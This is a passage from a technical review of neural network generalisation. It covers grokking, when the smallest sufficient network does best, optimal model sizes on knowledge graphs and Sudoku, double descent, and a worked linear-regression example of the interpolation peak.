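T_grok ∝ H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64)

where H is model size, D the amount of data, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the data shortens the wait by 76%, and doubling the model size by only 17%. The paper concludes that data coverage and regularisation, not capacity, mainly control when a network stops merely memorising. The exponents exaggerate the contrast somewhat. A training set cannot grow beyond the full list of questions, while a model can easily become a hundred times larger, which by the same formula would shorten the wait by 71%.

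Manir and Rupa also rank weight decay as the most important factor, and their results show how easily the effects of training settings can be mistaken for effects of the network itself. At one setting, all five of their four-layer networks failed to generalise within 400,000 steps. With twice the width, a higher learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay, all five succeeded. Because all three changed at once, we can't tell from this comparison what the extra width did.

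How weight decay sets the timing is also unsettled. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, argue that the delay between memorising and generalising is the time weight decay needs to shrink the large weights of a memorised solution to the smaller ones of the general rule. The delay should then be inversely proportional to the weight decay, as it roughly was in their experiments. Song and Ye found that a tenfold reduction in weight decay made the total time to generalise only about three times longer, and they conclude that shrinking weights cannot be the whole explanation.

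Memorising and generalising also overlap in time. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) separated each network into its final layer, which reads out the answer, and the earlier layers, which build an internal representation of the question. During grokking, the representation improved slowly from early on, while the final layer quickly adapted to the training examples. In one of Song and Ye's runs, the internal features that would later dominate had grown to twice the average strength by epoch 40, before training accuracy reached 99% at epoch 55 and test accuracy did so at epoch 95. A sudden rise in test accuracy can therefore follow a long period of gradual learning. Song and Ye's networks were probably also memorising during the period measured by T_gen, so T_gen does not measure generalising alone.

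### Generalising without a delay

A zero delay means that a network generalised no later than it fitted its own training set. It doesn't mean that the network generalised sooner than a larger one. In Song and Ye's fitted law the generalisation time falls as networks grow, so for p = 113 a network with 120,000 parameters needs about 220 epochs and one with 240,000 about 100. The larger network groks and still gets there first. (An epoch costs roughly in proportion to the parameter count, so the total computation is nearly the same for both. At the largest widths, with the learning rate fixed, training slowed down again.)

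These experiments also cannot show that small networks end up more accurate. Song and Ye stopped each main run once training and test accuracy had both reached 99%, so they did not record any later differences between sizes. Among network sizes that succeed, the results are consistent with small networks matching large ones.

The task also favours a clean result because every label is correct and a single exact rule answers every question, so fitting the data never conflicts with following the rule. Varma and colleagues expect ordinary tasks to involve many circuits with widely varying speeds and efficiencies, which would blur the sharp transition seen in modular arithmetic. Evidence for grokking on natural data also needs careful interpretation. Chou and colleagues re-examined a reported case on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and traced the apparent delay in generalisation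 to an unusual training set-up that had damaged the network's internal representation early on.

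## Experiments in which the smallest sufficient network does best

The grokking experiments ended too early to show whether small networks end up more accurate than large ones. An old rule of thumb, to use the smallest system that fits the data, implies that they do. Reed and Marks (1999) recommend it in *Neural Smithing*, a textbook on neural networks. They argue that a network with few degrees of freedom usually fits the largest regularities in the data and misses the smaller ones, some of which are accidents of the sample. A network with more degrees of freedom than training examples can fit the examples in many ways, and training error alone does not show which of these will generalise.

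On noisy data, the smallest network that fits every example sits at the interpolation threshold, where test error tends to peak. Reed and Marks warn against fitting noise exactly, so they evidently take the rule to mean the smallest sufficient network. In one demonstration, they fitted sums of evenly spaced bell-shaped curves to a known function. With 15 examples, a sum of 10 curves had a lower error than a sum of 20. With many more examples, the larger sums did better.

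### Early evidence against the rule

Experiments had already cast doubt on the rule when that book appeared. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, generated data with a network that had 10 hidden units and random weights, then trained new networks with 10 to 50 hidden units to reproduce its outputs. In principle 10 hidden units were enough for zero error, but with 2,000 training examples, networks with 40 had the lowest average error on both training and test data. None of the networks reached the optimum within the 500,000 updates allowed, but the larger ones came closer to it.

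The result held with only 200 examples, fewer than the 221 parameters of the 10-unit network. Networks with 30 hidden units had the lowest test error, and those with 5 to 9 units did worse than those with 10. On some tasks, though, the 10-unit networks did best, and Lawrence and colleagues expected the larger networks to lose their advantage if training could bring the small ones to zero error.

Four years later, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles (2000), in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, tested networks with 2 to 800 hidden units on seven problems, including pronouncing English text and steering a car from camera images. Each training set had only 100 to 1,000 examples, while the largest networks had about 100,000 parameters. They used early stopping, ending training when the error on held-out data was lowest. Oversized networks did worse than smaller ones on only three of the seven problems, and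 the difference was so small that it took many runs to confirm. Making a network slightly too small hurt performance more than making it far too large.

Their explanation is that training begins with small random weights. Large weights, which allow more complicated functions, develop only after many updates, so a network learns simple functions first. To check this on the pronunciation task, they saved the best network of each size from 10 to 400 hidden units and compared these networks' predictions with those of an 800-unit network throughout its training. The large network's predictions were closest first to those of the 10-unit network, then the 25-unit network, then the 50-unit network, and so on. A large network can therefore behave much like a small one if training stops at the right moment.

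Whether the smallest sufficient network does best depends on the optimiser. Conjugate gradient, a faster method, reached a lower training error on one artificial problem but overfitted significantly and was more sensitive to network size. Small networks also needed early stopping. On the pronunciation task, some got considerably worse when training continued past their best point.

### A best size for language models on knowledge graphs

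Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, report a clear case in which one model size did best. They trained language models from scratch on knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts in the form (head entity, relation, tail entity), such as (DC, is the capital of, USA). They tested the models on facts that were missing from the training data but followed from it. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. Each test question offered ten possible tail entities, so guessing would score 10%.

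Their first graph was FB15K-237, a standard sample of a large public database, with 310,116 facts about 14,505 entities. They presented the facts as sentences written by GPT-4, as sentences built from templates, and as bare triples in which random numbers replaced the names. The triples with random numbers gave the cleanest results, probably because real names carry clues of their own. The models used the Llama design and had from about 300,000 to 1.3 billion parameters.

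Training loss fell steadily as the models grew. After long training, however, test loss fell to a minimum at an intermediate size and then rose. The relevant measure of training length here is the number of times the data was repeated. In most of their later experiments, Wang and colleagues used 10,000 steps of 1,024 facts each, or about 100 passes through a graph of 100,000 facts. They used no weight decay.

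They define the optimal size through the lowest test loss that a network reaches at any point in its training:

optimal size for graph G = the smallest parameter count whose lowest test loss is within ε of the lowest that any size can reach

This is the smallest sufficient size when the stated level of performance is the best attainable loss, to within the tolerance ε. The definition doesn't require larger networks to do worse. Wang and colleagues write that larger models can match the optimum and that the U appears only under prolonged training, when overfitting sets in. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that a small network matches larger ones, and that it beats them only when they are trained well past their own best point.

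They also prove that the optimal size found with limited training settles at a fixed value as training gets longer. In their experiments it fell at first and then levelled off, which makes sense if small networks need more time to reach their lowest loss. The proof assumes that every network below the optimal size falls short by some definite margin. It does not cover larger networks, so only the experiments support the claim that those networks can match the optimum.

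### Graph search entropy

To find out what sets the optimal size, Wang and colleagues generated artificial graphs from random logical rules, each chaining two to four relations. They give the example that if X is a neighbour of Y, and Y is located in Z, then X is located in Z. More facts, more entities and more types of relation raised the optimal size, but the number of rules made little difference. A higher proportion of deducible facts raised the optimal size only up to a point.

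They then looked for a single measure of a graph's complexity that would cover these effects. Imagine walking through the graph from entity to entity along its edges, choosing each step at random in the way that makes the whole walk as unpredictable as possible. The uncertainty about the next entity is log λ bits per step, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, the table that records which entities have an edge between them. The relation on the next edge is uncertain too, by an average of Hʳ bits. The graph search entropy adds the two and multiplies by the number of entities, Nₑ:

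H(G) = Nₑ × (log λ + Hʳ)

Suppose that a graph has 10,000 entities, each with eight outgoing edges that lead to different entities and carry different relations. Then λ is 8, so log₂ λ is 3 bits. The relation is also one of eight equally likely ones, so Hʳ is another 3 bits, and H(G) is 60,000 bits. (The formula counts the same choice twice here, because knowing the next entity already fixes the relation. H(G) is better read as an index of how hard the graph is to search than as the amount of information in it.)

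Across the artificial graphs, the optimal size rose roughly linearly with graph search entropy, which accounted for 85% of its variation (R² = 0.85). Each extra bit of entropy required about 124 more parameters, or 0.008 bits per parameter. If the line passes close to the origin, the graph in the example would need about 7.4 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2 bits per parameter, some 250 times more, but they were counting plain facts rather than graph search entropy.

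Wang and colleagues also calculated the graph search entropy of FB15K-237 and used the line to predict its optimal model size, which came very close to the size they had observed. This is encouraging because they had fitted the line only to artificial graphs, but they tested it on only one real graph. They also found the optimal sizes by comparing a limited set of model sizes after 10,000 steps, which adds noise to the fit.

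Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the straight line. If the entities have random names, storing facts about one does not reduce the space needed for another, so a network needs parameters in proportion to the total uncertainty about the answers. The link to graph search entropy is the weak step. They calculate the uncertainty about a whole path through the graph, then treat the uncertainty about its end point as proportional to that, although many paths can lead to the same place. The fit to the data is therefore better support for the law than the proof is. They also caution that their results do not carry over directly to language models trained on large collections of ordinary text.

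### Two layers against four on hard Sudoku

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports a case in which the smaller network did better than the larger one. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) solves puzzles by applying one small network repeatedly. It keeps a current answer and a second set of numbers for intermediate results. In each cycle, the network updates the intermediate results n times and then the answer once. After T cycles, training compares the answer with the correct solution. Training runs up to 16 such rounds on the same puzzle, each starting from where the last one ended, which is called deep supervision.

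The main test was Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles with only 1,000 for training and about 423,000 for testing. Each training puzzle was shuffled in ways that respect the rules of Sudoku to make 1,000 extra versions. A solution counts only if every cell is right. TRM solved 87.4% of the test puzzles with two layers and about 5 million parameters, but 79.5% with four layers and 10 million parameters.

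Capacity was not the only thing that changed, however. To keep the total computation similar, Jolicoeur-Martineau halved n from 6 to 3 when doubling the layers. The two-layer network therefore ran 3 × (6 + 1) = 21 times per round and the four-layer one only 3 × (3 + 1) = 12 times. Other variants in the same paper show how much the remaining choices matter:

| Version of TRM | Parameters | Network runs per round | Puzzles solved |
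|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, two layers | 5 million | 21 | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for the answer and the intermediate results | 10 million | 21 | 82.4% |
| No averaging of the weights over training | 5 million | 21 | 79.9% |
| Four layers, less recursion | 10 million | 12 | 79.5% |
| Two layers, much less recursion | 5 million | 6 | 73.7% |

Reducing recursion without changing the parameter count lowered the score more than switching to four layers did, so some of the four-layer network's deficit may come from running fewer times. The version with two separate networks is a better test of parameter count because it doubles the parameters without changing the recursion. It scored five points lower. But it also prevents the two jobs from sharing learned parameters, so this comparison doesn't isolate capacity either. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that overfitting explains why recursion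 helps more than a larger and deeper network, but acknowledges having no theory for it.

A later replication shows that the stopping point matters as much as the number of layers. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) retrained the two-layer TRM twice with a slightly different recipe. The runs peaked at 88.4% and 88.1% of test puzzles solved, which confirms the original figure. By the end of training, test accuracy had fallen to 70.0% and 84.6%, even though training accuracy was still rising. The final gap between these two runs of the same network is nearly twice the gap between two and four layers in the original experiment.

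Glass and colleagues showed how far generalisation can change at a fixed parameter count, though they did not retrain the four-layer version. They replaced TRM's two sets of numbers with a single set. When that set held running averages of the network's outputs, the final networks solved 91.2% of test puzzles. Without the averaging, they solved 99.3% of the training puzzles but only 55.0% of the test ones. Similarly, a 5-million-parameter network in *Random Recursive Models* (2026) matched TRM when trained with deep supervision, but without it memorised the training puzzles and generalised poorly.

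Other work suggests that extra layers do no harm in themselves. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) describes a four-layer recursive network that learned from 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and failed on about 1 in 1,700 test puzzles. It is much narrower than TRM and has fewer parameters, so its result doesn't show whether extra capacity is harmful. Glass and colleagues cite a four-layer recursive model that scored 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, with one attempt per puzzle. TRM scored 44.6% with two attempts, but the four-layer model trained for twice as long.

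*Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) compared models of different depths, without recursion, that fill in a Sudoku grid over a series of steps. With 10 steps, 18 layers gave the highest share of valid solutions (95.2%), ahead of 30 layers (91.4%) and 6 layers (85.0%). With 40 steps, going from 6 to 30 layers raised the share from 95.8% to 97.2%, while running the same 6 layers five times raised it to 98.0%. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes strong Sudoku results to recurrence rather than parameter count, because a transformer without recurrence solved almost no complete puzzles and recurrent ones solved about half.

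The smallest sufficient size for this task is far below TRM's 5 million parameters. In *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) built the structure of Sudoku into the network, so that each cell exchanges information with the cells in its row, column and block. With about 16,000 parameters, the network solved roughly 99% of test puzzles. Larger versions did about as well, so this experiment shows no penalty for exceeding the smallest sufficient size. None of the rival networks they tried at that size solved more than 20%, although some also had the structure of the puzzle built in. When they saved memory by computing gradients through only the last part of the calculation, one version of their own network did worse, especially at small sizes. The smallest sufficient size therefore depends on the architecture and training method as well as the puzzle.

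### Finding solar panels with few images

Scarce data also featured in a practical comparison. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi (2026), in *When Bigger is Worse*, trained detectors to find rooftop solar panels in drone images of Madagascar. They used the five sizes of YOLO11, a widely used family of object detectors, which range from 2.6 to 57 million parameters. Combining these with four amounts of training data, three image resolutions and three random seeds gave 180 runs. Their main score, mAP₅₀, lies between 0 and 1 and rewards detections whose boxes overlap the true ones by at least half. The averages over the four amounts of data were:

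| Model | Parameters | 416 pixels | 640 pixels | 1,280 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11N | 2.6 million | 0.409 | 0.433 | 0.444 |
| YOLO11S | 9.5 million | 0.421 | 0.441 | 0.448 |
| YOLO11M | 20.1 million | 0.419 | 0.436 | 0.436 |
| YOLO11L | 25.4 million | 0.399 | 0.413 | 0.410 |
| YOLO11X | 57.0 million | 0.413 | 0.429 | 0.390 |

The second-smallest model came first at every resolution. In the best setting, with all the data and the highest resolution, it scored 0.469 and the smallest model scored 0.463, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. At high resolution, both detectors did better than the largest. The pattern is much weaker at 416 pixels, which Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi describe as the only resolution at which they evaluated all five models. There the smallest model came fourth, slightly below the largest. Some runs of the large models at high resolution did not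 fit in memory, so the averages in the last column may not be comparable.

Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi blame excess capacity. They divided each model's parameter count by its number of training images, which gave ratios from about 300 to 80,000, and found that scores tended to fall as the ratio rose. But cutting the data to a tenth makes the ratio ten times larger and also makes any detector do worse, so the trend would appear even if model size had no effect. Their headline figure is that the smallest model is 22 times as efficient as the largest, where efficiency is the score divided by the model's file size. The largest model's file is 21 times as big, so nearly all of that advantage comes from file size.

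Another possible explanation for the large detectors' weak results is that they had too little training for their size. All the models trained for 50 passes with the same settings, and Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi argue that all but the smallest were undertrained for their capacity. The reported scores come from the point of best validation performance, which should limit the damage from overfitting.

### When a good small network exists but training misses it

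A network can be large enough to represent a good solution, yet minimising its training loss may not produce that solution. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* for two-class classifiers with one hidden layer and every parameter between −1 and 1. They study the networks with the lowest possible training loss and do not consider how an optimiser would find them.

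Their main theorem concerns tasks that some network of width W₀ classifies perfectly. Its output must have the right sign on every input and be at least c away from zero. Now take any wider network, of width W, that minimises the training loss on N examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples,

accuracy ≥ 1 − O( W₀/(cW) + n L (W₀ + c) √(log 4n) / (c √N) + √(ln(2/δ)/N) )

where n is the number of inputs to the network, L measures how steep its activation function can be, and O hides a constant factor. More data shrinks the second and third terms, but only extra width shrinks the first. If W is barely larger than W₀, the first term may be so large that the guarantee is empty, however many examples there are.

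Width helps because the size of the parameters is limited. A wide network can contain several copies of the good small network and add up their outputs, which makes its correct answers more confident and lowers the training loss. If the lowest possible training loss is small enough, a network that reaches it can get only a few training examples wrong. With enough data, it will also get few new examples wrong.

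Yu and colleagues also construct a task on which narrow networks fail, since an empty guarantee does not prove that they do. At a certain width, some network classifies at least 99% of inputs correctly. Yet with enough training data, every network of that width that minimises the training loss is very likely to score 60% or less (guessing would score 50%). The task includes some outliers, and a small network can reduce its loss on them only by getting many ordinary cases wrong, while a sufficiently wide network can fit both.

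The 10-unit networks that Lawrence and colleagues trained did badly for a different reason. Their optimiser never reached the best weights for the training data, whereas in the constructed task those weights do badly on new data, so a better optimiser would not help. In both cases, a network can be large enough to represent a good solution but too small to reach it through training. The smallest sufficient size, as defined earlier, is the size of the smallest network that does reach a good solution through training.

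The theorem shows that such tasks exist, but not that they are common, and stopping training early might avoid the bad minimum. Yu and colleagues also show that the width needed depends heavily on the kind of network. If the labels alternate between two classes along a line of n points, a network with the common ReLU activation needs a width of at least n/2 to classify them all, while one built from sine waves needs only one hidden unit.

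### What the advantage of a small network depends on

In nearly all the experiments where a smaller network did best, there was little data for the size of the larger one, and more data tends to increase the best size. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, adding facts to the graph raised the optimal size. In the solar panel study, using all of the images instead of half improved YOLO11L's score by 0.025 and the smallest model's by only 0.007, so the larger model was still catching up at the full dataset size.

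Long training repeats the same examples, which gives a large network time to fit details that do not carry over to new data. If every network keeps the weights from the point in training when it did best on held-out data, most of the disadvantage of extra size can disappear, as it did for Caruana and colleagues. An experiment that compares sizes after a fixed and generous number of steps therefore measures which network overtraining harms least. That comparison is reasonable if there is no held-out data to show when to stop, but it does not rule out that the large network could have done as well.

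The effect of regularisation is harder to judge, because none of these recent comparisons shows how the sizes compare when each has its own well-chosen setting. Wang and colleagues used no weight decay, and Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi used one default value throughout. TRM is the strongest evidence that a smaller network can still do better with regularisation, since the four-layer version did worse than the two-layer one despite strong weight decay, averaged weights and a thousand variants of every puzzle. But a weight decay that suits two layers may not suit four, and the two versions also differed in recursion, so the cause is unclear.

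Even where data are scarce, the safest choice is probably a network slightly larger than the smallest that could do the task. Caruana and colleagues found that making a network slightly too small hurt performance more than making it much too large, and the theorem from Yu and colleagues gives one reason why. With early stopping, the main drawback of the extra size is more computation.

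## The peak in test error where a network can just fit its training data

Making a network slightly larger than its task requires usually does little harm, but on noisy data test error can peak at the interpolation threshold, as it did for the polynomials in the first section. Researchers saw the same peak in simple classifiers thirty years before measuring it in large neural networks.

### Sightings since 1989

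*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the effect to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to artificial data by least squares. When many classifiers fitted the data exactly, they chose the one with the smallest weights. Test error peaked when the number of training examples equalled the number of features (input values, each with its own weight). Opper and colleagues then proved that, in certain very large systems, this classifier improves as soon as the ratio of examples to features moves away from 1. In 1998 Skurichina and Duin showed that adding features made of random numbers could improve a classifier at the peak, and in 2000 Duin found similar curves on real data.

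Much of this early work came from physicists, who still find comparisons with physics useful. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, liken the interpolation threshold to a phase transition, an abrupt change such as water freezing.

Belkin and colleagues named double descent and found it in a wider range of models. In their clearest example, they trained a two-layer network on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, keeping the random weights in its first layer fixed. As they added features to the first layer, test error fell and then rose, as in the classical U-shaped curve, to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model could not classify new digits at all. With still more features, test error fell again, eventually below that of the best small model. They saw similar curves for random forests, which average many decision trees, and for networks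 with one hidden layer in which they trained all the weights.

Those last networks learned from 4,000 digits in ten classes. The threshold came at about 40,000 parameters (50 hidden units), the number of examples multiplied by the number of classes. By the same rule, a network would need a billion parameters to fit ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in a thousand classes, and Belkin and colleagues concluded that many ImageNet networks were still in the classical regime. The rule probably overstates the size needed for classification. It allows one parameter for every output on every example, which makes sense if each output has to match a target number exactly, but a classifier only has to give the right class the highest score. A million random labels from a thousand classes carry about 10 million bits, so at 2 bits per parameter a network could store them in about 5 million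 parameters.

Belkin and colleagues also suggest why so few people had noticed the peak. Classical statistics mostly used small, fixed sets of features, or regularisation, which flattens the peak. The results of training small neural networks depend so heavily on the starting weights that the variation can hide the peak.

### The peak in modern networks

Nakkiran and colleagues looked for double descent in the architectures people were using in 2019. They varied the width of three kinds of network: ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcuts between layers; a plain five-layer convolutional network; and a six-layer transformer. The image networks classified CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, with up to 20% of the training images deliberately mislabelled. The transformers translated German into English and English into French.

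Training was very long. The ResNets made 4,000 passes through the data with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, and the plain convolutional networks usually made 500,000 updates with stochastic gradient descent. The main image experiments used neither weight decay nor dropout. The results include these:

| Task and network | Labels made wrong | Peak as the network grows | Peak as training continues |
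|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10, five-layer network | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10, five-layer network | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, five-layer network | none | yes | no |
| Translation, transformer | none | yes | no |

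When test error peaked as the networks grew, the peak was near the interpolation threshold. The best evidence that the two are linked comes from experiments that moved the threshold. Adding wrong labels, adding training examples, or training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images each increased the network size needed to fit the training set, and each also moved the peak towards larger networks. The peak therefore follows the threshold and does not occur at a fixed number of parameters.

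A single large network can also pass through the threshold during training. When some labels were wrong, its test error fell, rose as its training error approached zero, and then fell again. A medium-sized network that could barely fit the data by the end of training went through only the fall and the rise, so stopping it early was better. A small network kept improving. With 10% label noise, the final error of a large network could be lower than its first minimum, so stopping at the first sign of a rise is not always best. None of the networks trained on clean labels showed this pattern over training time.

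### Effective model complexity and the critical regime

Nakkiran and colleagues explain these results in terms of effective model complexity (EMC), defined earlier as the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with close to zero training error. They compare it with n, the number of examples the network actually has to fit, and propose three regimes:

| Regime | EMC compared with n | What a higher EMC does to test error |
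|---|---|---|
| Under-parameterised | well below | lowers it |
| Critically parameterised | about equal | may lower or raise it |
| Over-parameterised | well above | lowers it |

A training procedure passes through the critical regime when a wider network or longer training raises EMC past a fixed n, or when more data raises n past a fixed EMC. Test error can peak in this regime.

Older measures of capacity can't locate the peak in this way. The VC dimension, for example, is the largest number of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible way. It doesn't depend on the actual labels or the training procedure, but changing either can move the peak.

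The hypothesis predicts the location of the critical regime better than its width. Nakkiran and colleagues do not define "well below" or "well above", and they say that the width depends on the data and the training procedure in ways they do not fully understand. If test error started to rise at a size far below the threshold, as in the classical picture, one could always say that the critical regime was wide for that task, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

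### How more data can hurt

Adding training examples lowers the curve of test error against network size, because more examples reveal more of the pattern. It also moves the peak to the right, because fitting more examples takes a larger network. A network well past the peak on a small dataset can therefore be at the peak on a larger one.

When Nakkiran and colleagues increased the training set for German-to-English translation from 4,000 to 18,000 sentences, transformers of some intermediate sizes got worse. For five-layer networks on CIFAR-10, four times as much data brought no improvement over a certain range of widths, although it helped much smaller and much larger networks.

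*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows that extra data can also do harm without a neural network, by fixing the number of features and varying the number of examples. However, the harm seems to depend on training to the end. Nakkiran and colleagues never saw it when they evaluated each network at its best point in training, though they knew of no reason why it could not happen.

### What label noise does to the peak

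On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, the test error of ResNet18 levelled off around the threshold without peaking, then kept falling as the networks grew. With wrong labels in the training set, the plateau became a peak, and more wrong labels made it higher and moved it towards larger networks. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found the same increase and shift, and concluded that a peak at the threshold is not a universal feature of deep learning.

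Nakkiran and colleagues give an intuitive explanation for the effect of noise. At the threshold, the network has effectively only one way to fit the data, and forcing it to fit even slightly wrong labels ruins the rest of the function. Larger networks have many ways to fit the same labels, some of which do little damage elsewhere.

Test error can still peak when the labels are clean. Peaks appeared on CIFAR-100 and in translation with no noise added, and on clean CIFAR-10 images when the networks had to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to the pictures. For the five-layer network on clean CIFAR-10 images, Nakkiran and colleagues report double descent with the Adam optimiser but not with stochastic gradient descent. The modular addition experiments described earlier also had no wrong labels, yet with little data some mid-sized networks did worse than smaller ones.

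Nakkiran and colleagues therefore think that label noise is a stand-in for something more general, a mismatch between the pattern in the data and the functions that the network can readily express. In their thought experiment, the wrong labels follow a fixed rule that is far too complicated for the network to learn. A perfect predictor could then get every label right, so strictly speaking there would be no noise. The network would still have to memorise those labels one by one, and the peak should look the same. This fits the results on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many images of each, but it is an argument rather than an experimental result.

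The peak is easy to miss in ordinary practice because labels are mostly correct, which keeps it small. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) also points out that double descent is no longer expected under common training methods such as early stopping.

### Two width sweeps from 2026

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing 20% of the labels with random ones. They trained eight networks at each width. Test error and test loss both peaked near the threshold, much as in the 2019 experiments.

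They then replaced every label with a random one. There was now nothing to learn, so the best a network could do was to give each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, for a loss of ln 10, or 2.303. At width 14, near the threshold, the average loss was 8.659, the same as if a network gave the actual label a probability of about 1 in 5,800 every time. This peak in the loss is entirely due to misplaced confidence. It doesn't appear in the error rate, because every network is right about one time in ten on random labels.

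The same run gives a rough check on the earlier storage estimates. If these networks have the same layers as Nakkiran and colleagues' five-layer networks, a network of width 14 has about 76,000 parameters. Fifty thousand random labels carry 166,000 bits, so the networks near the threshold were storing roughly 2.2 bits per parameter. That is close to the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured in language models after long training.

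Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, also reports double descent, on clean MNIST and clean CIFAR-10, but the published figures don't support it. On MNIST, with 10,000 training images, average test accuracy rose from 89.7% at width 8 to 96.9% at width 512, and only slipped to 96.8% at width 1,024. The first network to fit every training image had a width of 32, and it did better than both of the smaller ones. The CIFAR-10 results do contain a dip:

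| Channels in the first layer | Parameters | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72,990 | 39.8% | 32.9% |
| 8 | 152,082 | 45.8% | 27.6% |
| 16 | 337,050 | 90.7% | 56.1% |
| 32 | 814,122 | 100.0% | 65.8% |
| 64 | 2,196,810 | 99.9% | 69.7% |
| 96 | 4,150,890 | 99.9% | 72.0% |

Johannsen interprets the dip in test accuracy at 8 channels as the peak in test error at the interpolation threshold, but those networks got fewer than half of their training images right, so they were far from fitting the data. Their test accuracy also had a standard deviation of 17.5 points over five runs, compared with 2.3 or less at every other size, which suggests that some runs failed to train. The threshold lies between 16 and 32 channels, and test accuracy rises by almost ten points between those sizes.

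These figures do not rule out a narrow peak, because a sweep that doubles the width at nearly every step could skip one. Still, based on the 2019 results, one would expect steady improvement with clean CIFAR-10 labels and stochastic gradient descent. The absolute numbers are also hard to interpret, because what appears to be the same 32-channel network scores 65.8% in this comparison and about 84.7% elsewhere in the paper, with no explanation of the difference.

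### The loss function also matters

Test error peaked in the early experiments partly because of the loss function used to train the classifiers. Loog and colleagues note that in Duin's experiments a linear support vector machine improved steadily, with no peak. Its loss is zero for any example on the right side of the boundary by a sufficient margin, whereas least squares penalises any deviation from the target.

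Liu, Cai and Li (2025) found in *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation* that the loss function can also determine whether test loss falls again. Survival models predict the time until an event such as a patient's death, and must learn partly from records that stop before the event. Liu and colleagues trained four neural survival models without regularisation on simulated data, in which about 55% of the records were incomplete, and widened the networks until the training loss could fall no further.

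As the networks grew, the test loss of all four models first fell and then rose. For PC-Hazard, which models the rate of events over continuous time, the loss then fell again and settled above its first minimum. For DeepSurv, which gives each patient a relative risk, the second fall was slight and left the loss far above the first minimum. For Nnet-Survival and N-MTLR, which divide time into intervals, the loss had no lasting second descent and was very high in the largest networks.

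Liu and colleagues propose an explanation based on the size of the weights. They prove that none of the four losses can reach its lowest possible value with finite weights, so training can always reduce a large network's loss further by making the weights larger. They argue that the loss in PC-Hazard flattens out quickly enough for training to settle, while in the other models the weights keep growing and the predictions become more extreme.

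The proof applies to all four models, so it does not explain the difference between them. The need for unlimited weights is also not enough to prevent a second descent. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, needs them too, and the networks that Cheng and Spiegel trained with it still had a second descent. Liu and colleagues tracked only the test loss, which heavily penalises overconfident predictions, so a model could do badly on it and still rank patients by risk fairly well.

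### Where the smallest sufficient size falls on the curve

With noisy labels, the smallest sufficient network is usually smaller than the one at which test error peaks. In the random-feature experiment on MNIST, the best of the small models had far fewer than 10,000 features. Someone who enlarges a network until it reaches 100% training accuracy would pass the smallest sufficient size and stop close to the size with the highest test error.

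The smallest sufficient size can't be at the top of a peak, because a slightly smaller network would have a lower test error and would reach the required level first. It can coincide with the interpolation threshold if there is no peak there. In Johannsen's MNIST results, the smallest network tested that reached 95% test accuracy had a width of 32, and this was also the first to fit every training image. The match depends partly on the chosen level, since 90% would need only width 16 and 96% would need width 64. The test results show nothing unusual at width 32. When the labels are clean, an experimenter may have to look at training accuracy to find the threshold.

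A demanding performance requirement can also put the smallest sufficient network to the right of the peak. Belkin and colleagues found that test error in the second descent typically fell below the lowest point of the first, so only a network well past the threshold could match the best results. In the survival models, the first minimum was lower, so for any performance level these models can reach, the smallest sufficient network lies to the left of the peak.

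## Why the peak arises, worked out in linear regression

Test error also peaks at the interpolation threshold in linear regression, where the height of the peak has an exact formula. A linear model predicts an answer as a weighted sum of p features, and least squares fits the weights to n training examples. The interpolation threshold is p = n, where the model generally has just enough weights to fit every training answer.

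### How a small error becomes a large one

Suppose a model has two features and two training examples, with inputs (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The true answer always equals the first feature, so it is 1 for both examples, but measurement errors make the recorded answers 1.1 and 0.9. The only pair of weights that fits both recorded answers gives each feature a weight of 1. The first weight is right, but the second should be 0. The second feature varied so little in training that it needs a weight of 1 to account for errors of 0.1. For a new input of (1, 1), the model predicts 2 when the true answer is 1, an error ten times as large as those in the training answers.

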